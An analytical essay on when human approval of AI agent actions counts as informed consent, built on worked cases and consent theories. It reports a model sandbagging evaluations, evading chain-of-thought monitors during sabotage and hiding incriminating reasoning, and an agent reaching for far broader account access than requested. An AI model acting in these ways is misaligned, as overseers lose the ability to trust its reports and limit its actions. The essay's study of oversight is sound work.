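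Anthropic gives a similar example from its own offices. Someone asked for read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to use a role with full control over the account. The automated check detected that the role went far beyond the request. A person clicking through prompts might not have understood the role's technical name.

This suggests that a good description should state limits on an action's effects instead of listing its steps. An approver can understand "change nothing outside this folder, delete nothing you can't restore, and send no data elsewhere" without knowing which commands will run. Anthropic's automated check works partly this way, as it aims to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. Such limits would protect most people better than many prompts that they don't read.

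They help less with Omar, because nobody knows whether the microbe will stay within any limits he sets. He would be even worse off if he told the system to do whatever would best remove the algae, because he would not know what act he was permitting. That would be more like Cameron agreeing to a surprise from someone who is not a friend.

This position also requires disclosure, and there may be nobody who knows enough to disclose properly. The developer knows roughly how often its system fails, but not what a particular user keeps on her computer. The user's employer may know what is at stake but little about the system. Under Millum and Bromwich's rule, a company that never tested its system could disclose less than one that did, unless it had deliberately avoided finding out. Dougherty's duty leaves less of a loophole, because a company that sells an AI agent can reasonably be expected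 to know how often the agent destroys people's files.

### What would make the circumstances fair

Miller and Wertheimer's fair transaction model does not require Sumner, Nadia or Omar to understand anything in particular, so whether their consent is valid depends on what counts as fair.

*Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* proposes a disclosure that takes 60 to 90 seconds. The doctor says in one sentence that an AI system will assist and that a human remains responsible. She then gives the patient a short label listing the system's uses and limitations, offers more detail to anyone who wants it, and asks the patient to say in their own words what the system adds. Patients can also choose to have only humans review their case, without penalty.

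That last option may do the most for fairness, because a patient who cannot follow the explanation can at least choose something more familiar. But it helps little if there is no alternative, and *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* acknowledges that AI may be the only diagnostic tool available in some places.

When the problem is the number of decisions, fairness seems to require not asking people for more than they can make properly. A company that knows how few dangerous commands people catch after 50 prompts, and still treats the next click as informed permission, acts much like Dr Singh, who kept using an explanation she knew would mislead her patients. He et al. advise companies to set targets for how thoroughly people review code, and to decide in advance which changes can go through without human review.

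Anthropic has instead made its automated check the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, so the user in effect permits a range of actions in advance. This may well be fairer than a stream of prompts, since it is safer in Anthropic's tests and users can switch back. But setting a default does not obtain the user's agreement. Anthropic shows a notice to users who have not chosen a setting, and a user who closes it unread may not realize that she has permitted anything. Her approval would then not meet even Millum and Bromwich's minimum.

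Nadia's circumstances would be fairer if independent experts had worked through the proof, or if a separate program had checked that each step followed from the last. She would still have to check that the proof covered the right thing, because even a flawless proof that the software never exceeds the prescribed dose would not help a patient if the machine pointed the beam at the wrong organ. For Omar, fairness would mean a frank admission of what nobody knows and a way to stop the microbe if it starts to do harm.

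| | Approver must understand risks and alternatives | Disclosure and a grasp of the act are enough | Fair circumstances are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumner: too much to read | Valid if he knows roughly how likely and how bad the mistakes are | Valid within the limits of the description he approved | Valid if he has time, good evidence and a way to undo the change |
| Nadia: too difficult to follow | Valid if she knows how reliable such proofs are | Valid if she hears about any known weaknesses | Valid if someone independent has checked the proof |
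| Omar: unknown consequences | Invalid, or valid on the lenient version if he realizes that nobody knows the danger | Valid if he knows what will go into the lake and hears that the effects are unknown | Valid if the developer admits the uncertainty and can limit the harm |

The positions differ most on Omar's case. Sumner's approval is probably valid under all of them, which suggests that a person can validly authorize a very large amount of AI work without reading it all. If someone approved the same change with no tests and no idea of the risks, their approval would be valid under fewer of the positions.

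### When an approver may decline the details

Sumner chose not to read most of the new code, but he had a good idea of what he was skipping. Not everyone who asks an AI agent to stop interrupting does. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python. A Python program can do almost anything the user could do on that computer, so the exception is much broader than the user may think.

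Some patients interviewed for *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Care* wanted a clear account of how an AI system works and how safe it is, while others thought consent would be unnecessary if the results were sound. A short disclosure with optional detail can suit both groups.

Sreenivasan's and Dougherty's views on waivers suggest some limits on declining details. The approver should know what kind of action she is permitting and roughly the worst it could do, and should decide while she is still paying attention. A choice to skip all further questions means less if she makes it after 50 prompts, just to get on with her work. Nadia could skip the proof, since reading it did her little good, but not the facts about its reliability. Omar could decline a long list of speculative dangers if he accepted that the real one might be grave.

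### Relying on the system's own account

People who cannot examine an AI system's work often rely on what the system tells them about it. Many current models write out their reasoning in a "chain of thought" before they act, and developers monitor it for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra reports that this monitoring has become harder. Astra can control what appears in its chain of thought better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. In some tests it deliberately did badly on an evaluation without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them while carrying out sabotage.

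Those results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions, and that it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. The findings therefore do not show that Astra usually misleads its users, but they do make a reassuring account of its reasoning weaker evidence than it would be if the model could not control what it wrote.

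This matters for every position on consent. If Nadia's estimate of the risk comes only from the system that wrote the software, she may have a figure but no good reason to believe it. If the system leaves out a danger, her developer or employer may have failed to disclose something they could have discovered. It also seems unfair to ask her to rely on an account that nobody has checked.

Independent evidence reduces the problem. The copies of Claude that reviewed Bun's code saw the code but not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and were told to assume the code was wrong. But copies of the same model may miss the same mistakes. If each reviewer misses one mistake in ten, two reviewers will both miss only one in a hundred if their errors are unrelated, but still one in ten if their errors are always the same. Bun's existing tests were probably more valuable than the reviews because they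 did not depend on the reviewers' judgment.

### Rights that the approver cannot waive

Even if Omar understands the risk perfectly, he can give up only his own rights. Suppose a river runs out of his lake and his neighbours fish in it. His consent permits the developer to put the microbe in his water, but it does not release anyone from the duty not to poison the neighbours' fish. Each neighbour would have to consent separately.

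Asking everyone affected is rarely possible, and even if they were all asked, they might not all agree. If 1,000 households each independently had a 99.9 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all would agree would be only about 37 percent. Societies usually handle risks like this through laws and regulators, which need a justification other than the consent of each person affected.

Nadia is also approving a risk that falls mainly on other people. She can approve the software for the hospital, but she cannot consent to an overdose on behalf of its patients. Patients can consent to radiotherapy, though most will never hear about the proof. They rely on the hospital to have checked the machine, as Helen relied on her surgeon to have clean instruments. Similarly, Sumner could decide what went into Bun, but he could not give up the rights of users whose data a mistake might expose.

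An approver in this position has less freedom to decline information. Omar may choose to know little about a danger to himself, but Nadia may not do the same with a danger to patients, because her approval is meant to protect them. The same is true inside AI companies. Bodkin and colleagues quote a 2024 statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety that no AI system should copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". An engineer who gives that approval is acting for everyone the new system could harm, and none of them has agreed to let her skip the details.
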